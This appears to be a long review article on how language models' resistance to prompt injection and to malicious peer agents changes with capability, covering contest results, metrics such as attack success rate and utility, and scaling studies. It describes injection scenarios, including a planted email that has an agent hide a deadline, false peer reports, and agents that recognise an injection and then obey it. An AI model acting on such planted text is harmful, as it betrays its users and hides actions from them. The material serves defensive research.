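# How resistance to prompt injection and malicious peer agents changes as language models get stronger

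## What the question means and how resistance is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on someone's behalf, using tools to read email, open web pages or edit files. Strangers wrote much of the text it reads, and some of that text contains instructions aimed at the agent. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those from its user or operator (the business that runs the agent). Such text can also come from another agent that an attacker controls. Language models have become far more capable since researchers first described the problem, and studies disagree on whether this has made them harder or easier to take over.

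Suppose a user asks an assistant to check the inbox for anything urgent. One message looks like ordinary marketing but contains instructions to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and omit it from the summary. If the assistant complies, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this scenario in a public contest where people tried to hijack agents.

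The request could instead come from another agent that manages the user's calendar and reports that the contract is already signed. If the report is false, the damage is the same as before. But here the request could easily be genuine, because agents that share work have to act on one another's messages.

### How an agent reads its instructions

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model, which researchers often call the backbone model, does the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model operates under. The tools are the services it can use, such as an email account. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines the files and websites it can reach. The agent works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, checking the result and adjusting, until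 it finishes or needs input from the user.

Each result is added to the text that the model reads before its next step. That text is one continuous stream containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning and the marketing email, with labels marking where each part begins and what kind of source it came from. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as a new form of an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Conventional software can keep the two separate. For example, a well-written database program never executes what a visitor types into a search box. A language model has no such partition, so it has to infer where each part came from, using the label as one clue among several.

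Evidence suggests that models often identify the source of a text by clues other than its label, so a web page that sounds like the user can gain some of the user's authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which source the model was attributing a text to. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. On injected text, the readings matched the source that the text imitated, despite its true label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

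### Direct injection, indirect injection and malicious peers

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the injected text into the application, for instance to make a translation service do something other than translate. In an indirect injection, the text is in material that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool, and the user is usually the victim. CAISI calls attacks of this second kind agent hijacking.

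A peer agent is another AI agent that sends messages to the agent under test. It is malicious if an attacker built it, wrote its instructions or took it over. An attacker can take over a peer through indirect injection, so an honest peer may become malicious without any change in its name or position in the system.

Ignoring every instruction in a web page is a crude but fairly effective defense. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built their training data on the assumption that any instruction found while browsing or using a tool was illegitimate, and trained the model to respond as if it had never seen it. This rule costs little in usefulness for an agent that summarizes web pages, but agents that divide up a job could not work under it because they would ignore the tasks their coordinating agent assigned.

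A subtler rule has to specify which agents may instruct which others. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, bases this on each party's role in the conversation, even when both parties are the same model. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, operators and users, and another AI can fill one of these roles. When one instance of Claude assigns tasks to others, it is their operator or user, and they should follow its instructions. It should treat whatever they send back as information, including any instructions it contains. An agent negotiating on someone else's behalf is not a principal. Claude need not obey it, should be courteous if it is courteous in return, and may treat it with suspicion once it shows ill intent. Anthropic acknowledges that roles are sometimes ambiguous or clear only from context.

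An assistant that knows exactly whose orders to follow can still be misled by the calendar agent. It could correctly decide that the calendar agent has no right to give it orders, and treat the message only as information that someone has signed the contract. If it accepts that information as true, it may mark the email as read on its own judgment, because a settled deadline is not urgent. A malicious peer can therefore succeed with a false report and no command. Web pages can also contain false information, but an agent normally has far more reason to rely on a peer agent's report than on a marketing email.

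### Refusing harmful content and ranking sources

Developers train models against bad requests in two ways, and tests of injection often don't separate the two. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests whose content is harmful, whoever makes them. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions and trains the model to follow the ranking when they conflict. In the version Wallace and colleagues proposed, the developer's message ranks highest, followed by the user's, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. It should ignore one that conflicts with them if it can, and refuse only if it has no other way to proceed. They reported that this training made a GPT-3.5 model considerably harder to attack.

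The deadline email shows why the distinction matters. Marking an email as read is harmless in itself and users ask for it every day, so refusal training gives the model no reason to decline. The problem is that the request comes from a source that isn't entitled to give instructions. Dziemian and colleagues built their contest around actions like this, which resemble what the agent is already doing. When a user asks for help with a fraudulent email, by contrast, the source is entitled to give instructions but the content is harmful. Attempts to get a model past its refusals are called jailbreaks. As Wallace and colleagues point out, these often contradict no earlier instruction, so ranking sources does little to stop them.

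OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, deals with both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document's core as a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. OpenAI's October 2026 *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* regrouped the guidance around five values, listing faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization separately.

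Many injected tasks in published tests are obviously harmful, which makes resistance to injection harder to measure. One task that CAISI tried to make an agent perform was sending an innocuous email to an outsider, and another ended in a ransom demand. A model might refuse to demand a ransom because extortion is wrong, without noticing that the instruction came from a file. A good score on a test full of obviously harmful tasks therefore partly reflects refusal training, and the same model may still send the innocuous email.

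### What "stronger" can mean

Capability is how well a model does ordinary tasks, but studies rarely measure that directly, and the stand-ins they use differ:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, which is the usual measure for openly released models and which many commercial developers keep secret;
- the score on a benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions;
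- the release date, or the generation within a series;
- the rank in a family, as with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in ascending order;
- thinking time, meaning how much intermediate reasoning the model writes before it acts, which a developer can often vary without touching the model itself.

Tier, release date and benchmark score do not always rank models the same way. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is in a lower tier than Nova 1 Premier, but it was released later and scored higher on the benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues used. Thinking settings also complicate comparisons. The contest's organizers switched thinking off for most models to keep the comparison fair, but left it on for three, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Any difference between Haiku and the larger Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, could therefore reflect thinking as well as tier. The capability scores came from outside the contest,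 so they may describe models under settings that the attackers never faced.

Release date is the most misleading proxy for model strength, because developers usually change both a model's general ability and its training against attacks between generations. If the newer model resists better, we can't tell from the date alone which change was responsible. Comparing several sizes of one model that received the same training avoids this problem, but it excludes most of the commercial models that people use as agents.

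### Counting successes

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as success. Contestants in the email contest made 271,588 distinct attempts and, after seeing what the agent did, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The judges accepted 8,648, which is 3.2% of the attempts and 12.8% of the submissions. Dziemian and colleagues base their rates on attempts. They also defined success strictly. In most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply, so an agent that marked the deadline email as read and then said so would have counted as resisting.

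Success per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the 13 models in the contest, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. Gemini was therefore seventeen times as vulnerable as Claude when measured by attempts, but a little under three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. Success per attempt is closer to the risk from an attacker who gets one try, while success per scenario is closer to the risk from many attackers who keep trying. Success per scenario also rises with the number of attempts, so it allows a fair comparison only between models that faced roughly equal effort.

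A third measure is success within *k* attempts, which allows the attacker a fixed number of tries. If every try had the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* tries works would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 39%, so a rate that looks negligible may matter for an agent that reads thousands of emails.

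Putting an average success rate into the formula tends to overstate how much repeated attempts help, because success rates differ between tasks. CAISI took five injected tasks and ran each attack 25 times against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, the formula would give practically 100%. The tasks must therefore have differed a great deal, with some attacks working most of the time and at least one failing on nearly every attempt.

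Repeating an attack is also different from adapting it. CAISI's 25 runs repeated the same attack and relied on the randomness in a model's output. An adaptive attacker sees how the target responds and revises the attack, so the chance of success may rise with each try. Results against a fixed set of attacks can also mislead, as Ye and colleagues explain, because two models can get the same score for different reasons. One model may ignore an injected command because it has identified the web page as data, so new wording should make no difference. Another may ignore the command because it recognizes the pattern from similar attacks in training, so an unfamiliar attack may succeed.

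An agent that does nothing can also achieve a low attack success rate, so careful studies report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Utility under attack is the same share when injected text is present. An assistant that spots the instruction in the marketing email and stops work without returning a summary has defeated the attacker, but its user may still miss the deadline. Wallace and colleagues similarly noted that a model trained never to follow instructions in lower-ranked text would be safe from injection but much worse at its job.

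Utility matters even more when the models being compared differ in strength. Some injected tasks take several steps, and a weak model may try to obey the attacker but fail to complete them. Its low attack success rate alone would suggest caution, but its utility will probably be low too, and together the two results suggest incompetence.

Finally, results depend on whether a test covers a backbone model or a finished product. The contest's organizers wanted to test the models alone, so they asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen inputs and outputs. Customers get the model and the filters together. Anthropic notes that the industry has no rigorous, standardized way to compare agents' resistance to injection, and that companies test their own systems by their own methods.

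Some researchers expect stronger models to resist attacks better because they keep better track of who is speaking and what the user wants. Others think greater capability doesn't improve resistance and may even make it worse, because a model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow an attacker's instructions more reliably.

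## Why greater capability could help the attacker or the defender

### Why stronger models might be easier to take over

The pessimistic argument is that more capable models follow instructions more reliably, which is much of what makes them useful, but still can't fully separate instructions they should obey from text they should only read. If so, they should follow planted instructions more reliably too. *Silent Egress* (2026) extends this reasoning to a model that follows instructions perfectly, which would carry out injected ones exactly as written.

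*Silent Egress* lists other ways in which greater ability could help an attacker. A model that uses tools reliably is more likely to issue a working command once an attacker has misled it. A model that can read more text at once leaves more room for injected text, and better reasoning makes attacks with several steps easier to carry out. The paper's experiments used only a small open model with 7 billion parameters, so they did not test these claims on larger models.

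In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) trained three small open models solely to summarize product reviews, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same summaries, and attacked all four. The better a model's summaries, the more often attacks succeeded, from about 10% for the worst summarizer to 100% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They concluded that models that follow instructions better also follow malicious instructions better. Their data only weakly support this. GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the largest of the four and the only one with general training in following instructions, so either difference could explain its result. The two worst summarizers differed by only two successful attacks out of 144 attempts each.

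*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, describing attacks that Google DeepMind had run on successive Gemini models since early 2024. The models' general abilities improved dramatically over that time, but their resistance did not improve to match, and models that followed instructions better were occasionally easier to attack. Shi and colleagues also thought that the gain in ability from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 had probably reduced the benefit of training the newer model against attacks written in ordinary language. They conclude that greater capability does not automatically make models more secure and sometimes makes them less so, which is a milder conclusion than that of *Silent Egress*.

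### Why they might be harder to take over

The optimistic argument starts from the same weakness, that a model has to infer who is speaking. More capable models understand more, so they should be better at telling where a quoted document ends and an instruction begins, and at recognizing from a request's likely effects that the user would not want it. They should also keep track of the original task over a long job, which would make an irrelevant command easier to notice. If so, they should act on planted instructions less often.

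Some evidence suggests that greater capability can help the defender. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections placed in web pages and found that stronger models benefited more consistently from structural cues such as HTML markup. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that process product documents and found larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI more resistant than others. In one case, a document contained an instruction to change a quoted price to one cent, but the model reported a suspected injection and used the real figure of $11,040. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that open reasoning models generally resisted injection better when they could write more intermediate reasoning. Shi and colleagues allowed that capability may help when a model deliberately reasons about the threat, but did not expect it to help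 otherwise in the short term.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a model that understands an attack will resist it. Some models in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* warned that a page contained an injection and then followed it. An agent can also follow an injection while still doing the user's task. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites for the user's task and carried out both. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs that contained an attack, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have found nothing wrong.

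A stronger model may also notice instructions that a weaker one would miss. The programmer Simon Willison describes a test from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* by Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024). The test hides a question in a longer text, and a model fails if its output contains the answer. Stronger models such as GPT-4 could score worse, presumably because they were more likely to notice the hidden question and answer it.

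### Why capability might matter little

On a third view, a model could correctly identify who wrote every sentence and still have no rule about whose instructions to follow. That rule would come from training, and developers can train a weak model thoroughly or a strong one carelessly. Capability alone would then predict little about resistance.

Wallace and colleagues made the first premise explicit when they proposed the instruction hierarchy. They compared a language model to an operating system that gives every program full control of the machine. Computer scientists solved that problem by assigning programs different levels of privilege, and faster processors would not have solved it.

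Comparisons between commercial models seem to support this view. In their contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that attack success rates varied widely among models with similar scores on science questions, and judged that a model's family and training recipe mattered more than its raw ability. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo followed a planted instruction in 97% of trials and the much newer GPT-4.1 mini in 96%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano.

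This scatter could mean that capability has no effect, or that differences in training hide its effect. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) suggests the second explanation. Among three Llama models with no special defense, the one that followed instructions best had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark, and defensive training lowered the rate for all three. Two of the models were the same size, so size alone can't explain the ranking.

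In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that larger models without safety training were not consistently harder to attack, but that they needed fewer examples to learn from adversarial training (training on attacks). If that carries over to agents, capability gives little protection by itself but makes protective training more effective.

### Three steps to a successful attack

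Much of the disagreement comes from treating an attack as a single event. For an attack to work, the model has to register the planted instruction, which means reading it and understanding that it asks for something. The model then has to adopt the instruction as something to act on, and finally it has to complete the attacker's task. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{registers}) \times P(\text{adopts, once registered}) \times P(\text{completes, once adopted}).$$

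Each probability covers only the cases that passed the previous step, so multiplying them gives an exact result even if the steps are not independent. A false report from a malicious peer goes through the same steps, except that the model accepts a claim, such as that the contract is signed, instead of a command.

The following three models are invented, and their numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

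| Invented model | Registers | Adopts | Completes | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The small model adopts four out of five of the attacker's instructions that it registers. Attacks on it succeed only 16% of the time because it often fails to register the instruction or to complete the task. If the attacker chose a task so easy that the model always completed it, the success rate would rise to 40%.

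The middle model adopts instructions as readily as the small model and is much better at registering and completing them, so attacks succeed 58% of the time. The large model registers almost every instruction and could complete almost any of them, so its safety depends entirely on rejecting 90% of those it registers. If it adopted 17% instead of 10%, attacks would succeed as often as they do against the small model. If it adopted 80%, like the other two models, attacks would succeed 75% of the time.

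In this example, the attack success rate rises and then falls as capability grows. Researchers who tested only the small and middle models would conclude that capability helps the attacker, while those who tested only the middle and large models would conclude that it helps the defender. Comparing only the small and large models would show a modest improvement in resistance but miss that the middle model is the most vulnerable.

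McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, give a similar account of tasks that contain an easier, distracting task. Small models can do neither task and answer more or less at random. Larger models do the distracting task instead of the real one, and still larger models may be able to do the real one. In their prompt injection test, performance fell at the largest sizes they tried, once models were good enough to obey the injected command.

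Both sides can accept that a more capable model is usually more likely to register a malicious instruction and to complete it, but they disagree about how likely it is to adopt the instruction. Pessimists expect that likelihood to stay high or rise, because helpful models adopt instructions. Optimists expect it to fall as models' understanding improves, and those who put training first expect it to depend on how the developer trained the model.

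### When incompetence looks like safety

Like the small model, real agents have started on an attacker's goal without finishing it. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in copies of a discussion forum and a code-sharing site, then measured how often agents started on the attacker's goal and how often they achieved it. Agents started in 16% to 86% of cases and finished in at most 17%. The researchers labeled the actions of a GPT-4o agent by hand and found that it took a first step toward the attacker's goal in nearly half of cases. It then often got lost and clicked on irrelevant things, even when its written reasoning showed that it was still pursuing that goal.

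An agent can appear secure only because it is too weak to finish the attacker's task, which has been called "security through incompetence". In a test of two OpenAI models in the same harness, both trained on the instruction hierarchy, attackers diverted GPT-4o-mini in 54% of cases but never achieved their goal. They diverted the stronger o1 in 86% of cases and achieved their goal in 17%. GPT-4o-mini looks perfectly secure if only the attacker's final success is counted, but it also completed only 30% of its users' simple tasks, against 70% for o1. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) likewise found that every model tested attempted the attacker's goal more often than it achieved it.

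This kind of protection disappears as agents improve. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robot arms, and indirect injections succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases in every setting. With GPT-6 Astra, overall attack success rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. Because the success rate of indirect injections varied so little, most of that rise probably came from the other cases, which included harmful requests from users. The rise supports the idea that a more capable agent finishes more of the harmful tasks it starts, but it is weaker evidence on whether greater effort makes an agent easier to hijack.

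Incompetence can also affect the earlier steps. In *Invisible Ink Threats*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) placed agents directly in front of the planted text and counted an attack as successful if the agent showed an intention to carry it out, whether or not it finished. One group of attacks asked for small extra actions, such as opening a page or subscribing to a post. These worked 75% of the time on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 35% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only about 10% of the time on GLM-5V-Turbo. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker models' low scores to "incompetence rather than genuine defense". Since agents didn't have to complete the action, the weaker models would have to have failed to understand the false explanation that came with the request. That is plausible, but the results don't rule out that they understood the request and ignored it. GPT-5.1 is a strong model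 but almost never fell for these attacks, which Zhang and colleagues credit to its safety training.

### Why refusal training covers only part of the problem

Refusal training can keep a model from adopting a planted request only when the request looks harmful in itself. If a user asks for help installing software and the planted text asks the model to install a package, nothing in the content triggers a refusal. Shi and colleagues argue that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions because it treats them as legitimate. *Silent Egress* adds that when an attacker presents a malicious action as part of the user's task, a model may treat carrying it out as helpful.

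Zhang and colleagues built their test around such requests. When the user stated only a general goal, the seven agents went along with between 52% and 90% of the attacks. When the user also prescribed the steps to take, all seven went along with fewer attacks, and the range fell to between 37% and 74%.

Asking the user to approve suspicious steps did not help, because a request that looks harmless to the model usually looks harmless to the user too. Three non-expert volunteers approved 68% to 77% of the malicious actions that agents asked them about. In a simulation of this approval step, attack success rose by about 8 percentage points on average, apparently because agents that had been hesitating went ahead once the user approved.

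### The chance of takeover and the damage afterward

A success rate counts every successful attack equally, but an attacker can do more with a capable agent than with a weak one. The expected harm from an attempt is its chance of success multiplied by the damage it does if it succeeds. In the invented example, attacks succeed about 1.7 times as often against the small model as against the large one. If a successful attack on the large model does more than 1.7 times as much damage as one on the small model, the large model is the greater risk.

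*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested planted instructions that take effect later in the conversation, with nine kinds of attacker goal, including credential theft and financial fraud. The two most capable models carried out attacks for seven to nine of the goals. The smaller Qwen models were vulnerable almost exclusively to one, which involved access through Slack, and then at most 19% of the time. They refused the rest, often identifying the text as phishing. These refusals were not due to a lack of ability, so in this test the weaker models were both harder to take over and less useful to an attacker who succeeded.

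Damage also depends on how much access people give an agent. An agent that can only read email can't send money, however thoroughly an attacker has misled it. People are likely to give capable agents more access because those agents can do more with it, so damage may grow even while the success rate falls. Damage also grows when the same text works against many users. Shi and colleagues were most concerned about these attacks, which an attacker can write once and reuse with little effort.

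OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. A company that expects some employees to be fooled limits what any one of them can do alone. Limiting an agent in the same way reduces the damage when it is taken over, but not how often that happens. A deployed system can therefore become safer even if its underlying model remains just as easy to mislead.

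### What each argument predicts

If greater capability helps the attacker, larger models in the same family should follow planted instructions at least as often as smaller ones, provided none has been trained to resist attacks. As agents improve, they should also finish a larger share of the attacker's tasks they start, and success rates should rise most for tasks with many steps.

If capability helps the defender, adoption should fall as models get stronger even when their training stays the same, and more thinking time should reduce it further. Adoption should also fall for harmless-looking requests, unfamiliar wording and false reports from peer agents, because a model that understands the situation can resist a trick it has not seen before. If adoption fell only for blatantly harmful requests, the cause would more likely be refusal training than capability.

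If training determines how well a model resists attacks, equally capable models from different developers should differ widely in resistance. Retraining a model against attacks should also change its resistance far more than switching to a larger model with the same original training. The results of Howe and colleagues suggest that size and training should matter together. Size should make no consistent difference before models are trained against attacks, but larger models should become more resistant than smaller ones when all of them learn from the same number of attacks.

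## Experiments that compare model sizes

The most direct test of these predictions is to attack several sizes of the same model. Even this comparison is imperfect, because developers don't always train every size the same way after the first stage, which produces a base model that predicts text. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to do what users ask. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 relied heavily on base models, while the recent experiments on agents used tuned models.

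### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a 2022 public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran it, received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, one of which tested prompt injection. The prompt began with an instruction to repeat or capitalize sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them. It then gave a few worked examples with ordinary sentences, followed by a final sentence that contained a command. The correct response was to copy out the command without obeying it.

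The other ten winning tasks offered a choice of answers, so the organizers could count correct ones. The injection task had one correct continuation and no fixed set of wrong ones, so they used the probability that the model gave to the correct text. The score, called loss, is

$$L=-\log P(\text{correct continuation}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

Loss is zero if the model is certain of the correct text, and rises as the probability it assigns to that text falls. Loss is about 2.3 at a probability of 10% and about 4.6 at 1%. A model would usually fail to copy the sentence at either probability, even though the loss doubles. McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that loss on this task could therefore rise just because models became more confident in a wrong answer. An attack success rate would hardly change in that case.

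The smallest models had high loss. Loss fell as models grew, until training reached about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then rose again in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues think loss fell at first as models learned to follow the pattern in the worked examples, before they were capable enough to obey the injected command.

A model that can't copy a sentence scores badly on this measure, whereas an attack success rate would make it look safe. But loss alone doesn't distinguish a model that failed to copy from one that obeyed the attacker. Most of the models were base models. At large sizes, the models with the highest loss came from two tuned series, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. McKenzie and colleagues thought these models' better instruction following might be the reason.

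### Still larger models, and the effect of an example

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM on the eleven winning tasks. PaLM is a Google base model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, which the paper called U-shaped scaling, rose steadily on one, and kept falling on four.

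Injection was one of the four, so the finding that inverse scaling often reverses in larger models did not extend to injection in its original form. The paper's main graph, which shows average performance recovering at the largest size, also leaves out injection because it averages only the ten tasks scored by accuracy.

The trend did reverse when Wei and colleagues added one solved example from the same set of problems to the prompt. The example showed the model a command that it should copy rather than obey. Even then, the model with 540 billion parameters did at best slightly better than the one with 1 billion.

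A single example also affected resistance in a more realistic task. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, asked models to translate 817 questions between English and four other languages. In the attacked version, each question began with an instruction to answer it instead of translating it. They tested Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With no example in the prompt (zero-shot), larger base models resisted less than smaller ones. With one example, larger base models generally resisted better, though in some cases the middle size did worst. Among the tuned chat versions, resistance clearly fell and then rose with size.

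Even with an example in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3 and its tuned counterpart InstructGPT got worse at the largest size when translating from English into German or French. Two later models of the same size, from the GPT-3.5 generation, reversed the trend, so the difference must have come from something other than size. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggested training on code or instruction tuning, but instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation because InstructGPT had it too.

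Sun and Miceli-Barone counted any output that ended in a question mark as a translation. When they checked by hand, they found that Llama 2, given no example, often repeated the English question instead of translating it, so only its results for translation into English are usable. The larger Llama 2 models also seemed to do worse than the smaller ones on questions that contained no attack, so injection may account for only part of the decline.

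They also reported that models did worse when the question and the injected instruction were in English, and linked this to the large share of English in the training data. Under attack, average accuracy fell from 90% to 63% for translation from German into English, and from 73% to 49% for English into German. These are drops of 27.5 and 24.5 points, so the averages give little reason to think that injections work better in English.

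### Has the early trend lasted?

In 2022, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen attacked GPT-3 and several other models, and published the results in 2025 as *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*. They reported that larger models were more vulnerable. Attempts to replace the model's task with the attacker's succeeded 7.85% of the time on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 24.28% of the time on Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters).

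The rest of their results don't fit this trend. From smallest to largest, the four GPT-3 models had attack success rates of 26% (Ada), 31% (Babbage), 18% (Curie) and 24.28% (Davinci). The paper's text describes Davinci as about four times as vulnerable as Ada, which contradicts its tables. Ada has only 350 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2, yet attacks on it succeeded more than three times as often. Instruction tuning is a more likely explanation than size, because the GPT-3 models tested were instruction-tuned and GPT-2 was a base model. Sandoval and colleagues did not report how well the models did their ordinary tasks, but they observed that GPT-2 produced text related to the injected command without carrying it out, which looks more like inability than resistance.

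They also wrote that research from 2024 and 2025 confirms the trend for models such as GPT-4 and Claude, but they gave no figures, and the trend does not hold in general. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, small models followed injections in web pages 4.2% of the time, large open models 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed commercial models 0.6%. Some low rates in that test came from models that failed before they produced usable output. Small models probably failed this way more often, in which case the true gap is wider. In the public contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, which is a tier above Haiku and Sonnet, had the lowest rate. The trend still appears within some model families, such as the three undefended Llama models in *Meta-SecAlign*.

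### Qwen and Gemma agents

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, kept an agent's tools and tasks fixed and changed only its backbone model, using tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. With 0.6 billion parameters, the agent completed 10.2% of its users' tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. With 4 billion, it completed 30.8% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. Task completion peaked at 32.1% with 8 billion parameters. With 14 billion, task completion fell to 27.7% and attack success fell to 18.7%.

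Zhu and Yang attribute the tiny model's low attack rate partly to its limited ability. That explanation fits the largest model less well, because it completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as the 4-billion-parameter model, but fewer than half as many attacks succeeded against it. To separate partial from complete success, they also measured how far each agent got through the attacker's steps. On average, the 8-billion-parameter model completed 51.1% of the steps and the 14-billion-parameter model 28.8%, so the larger model's lower attack rate was not only due to failures at the last step.

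However, this progress score is flawed because it can count work on the user's own task as progress toward the attacker's goal. In one example, the user wants to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages, while the attacker wants the agent to collect every channel's messages and post them to a website. Both tasks require listing the channels and reading them, which makes up five of the attacker's six steps, so an agent that never posted anything scored 0.83.

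The drop at 14 billion parameters could also come from the attacks. Zhu and Yang generated them with a model that they had trained, by default, on the reactions of the 4-billion-parameter agent, so the attacks may have suited that agent best. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, avoided this problem by using one fixed style of attack on every model. They also used AgentDojo and tuned models, with thinking switched off. The last column below divides attack success by utility to adjust roughly for differences in competence.

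| Undefended model | Utility without attack | Attack success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.5% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 33.0% | 12.4% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.4% | 19.5% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.0% | 29.9% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 38.1% | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.5% | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 81.4% | 38.4% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 90.7% | 20.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.8% | 12.3% | 0.13 |

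Within Qwen3, attack success rose more than fourfold with model size and utility rose nearly fourfold, so the ratio of attack success to utility hardly changed. Most of the rise in attack success is what we would expect if larger models simply completed more of the tasks they attempted, whether the user's or the attacker's. In Gemma 4, Google's open model family, utility roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models, but attacks succeeded about sixty times as often, and greater competence is very unlikely to account for all of that increase. In Qwen3.5, the larger model was slightly more useful and considerably harder to hijack. The ratio corrects only crudely for competence, since the attacker's tasks may be easier or harder than the user's.

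Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to prompt injection. This was true of the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models they tested, but not of Qwen3.5. Size was also a poor predictor of vulnerability across developers. Among models with 8 billion parameters, attack success ranged from 3.6% for Llama 3.1 to 31.9% for IBM's Granite 4.2, a larger difference than between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models.

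In both studies, attacks on Qwen3 succeeded more often as model size increased from the smallest models to 4 billion parameters, and utility also rose. The results are harder to reconcile above 8 billion. Zhu and Yang saw attack success fall sharply at 14 billion, while Xu and colleagues, who did not test that size, saw it rise further at 32 billion. The 14-billion model may be an exception, or it may have resisted the attacks because they had been fitted to a smaller related model.

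### Removing incompetence from the comparison

An experiment can limit the effect of general competence by using an ordinary task that nearly every model can do. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this with five tuned Qwen2.5 models and short synthetic prompts. Attack success was 32.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 37.5% at 1.5 billion, 37.1% at 3 billion, 47.0% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. The ten-point rise from 3 to 7 billion is hard to attribute to general competence, because the three largest models completed 100% of the ordinary tasks.

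The fall at 14 billion parameters is weaker evidence, because a gap of 4.5 points could easily be chance with only 480 prompts. Yu and colleagues had also compressed the largest model to fit it on one graphics card. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, also completed every ordinary task, but attacks on it succeeded only 27.1% of the time.

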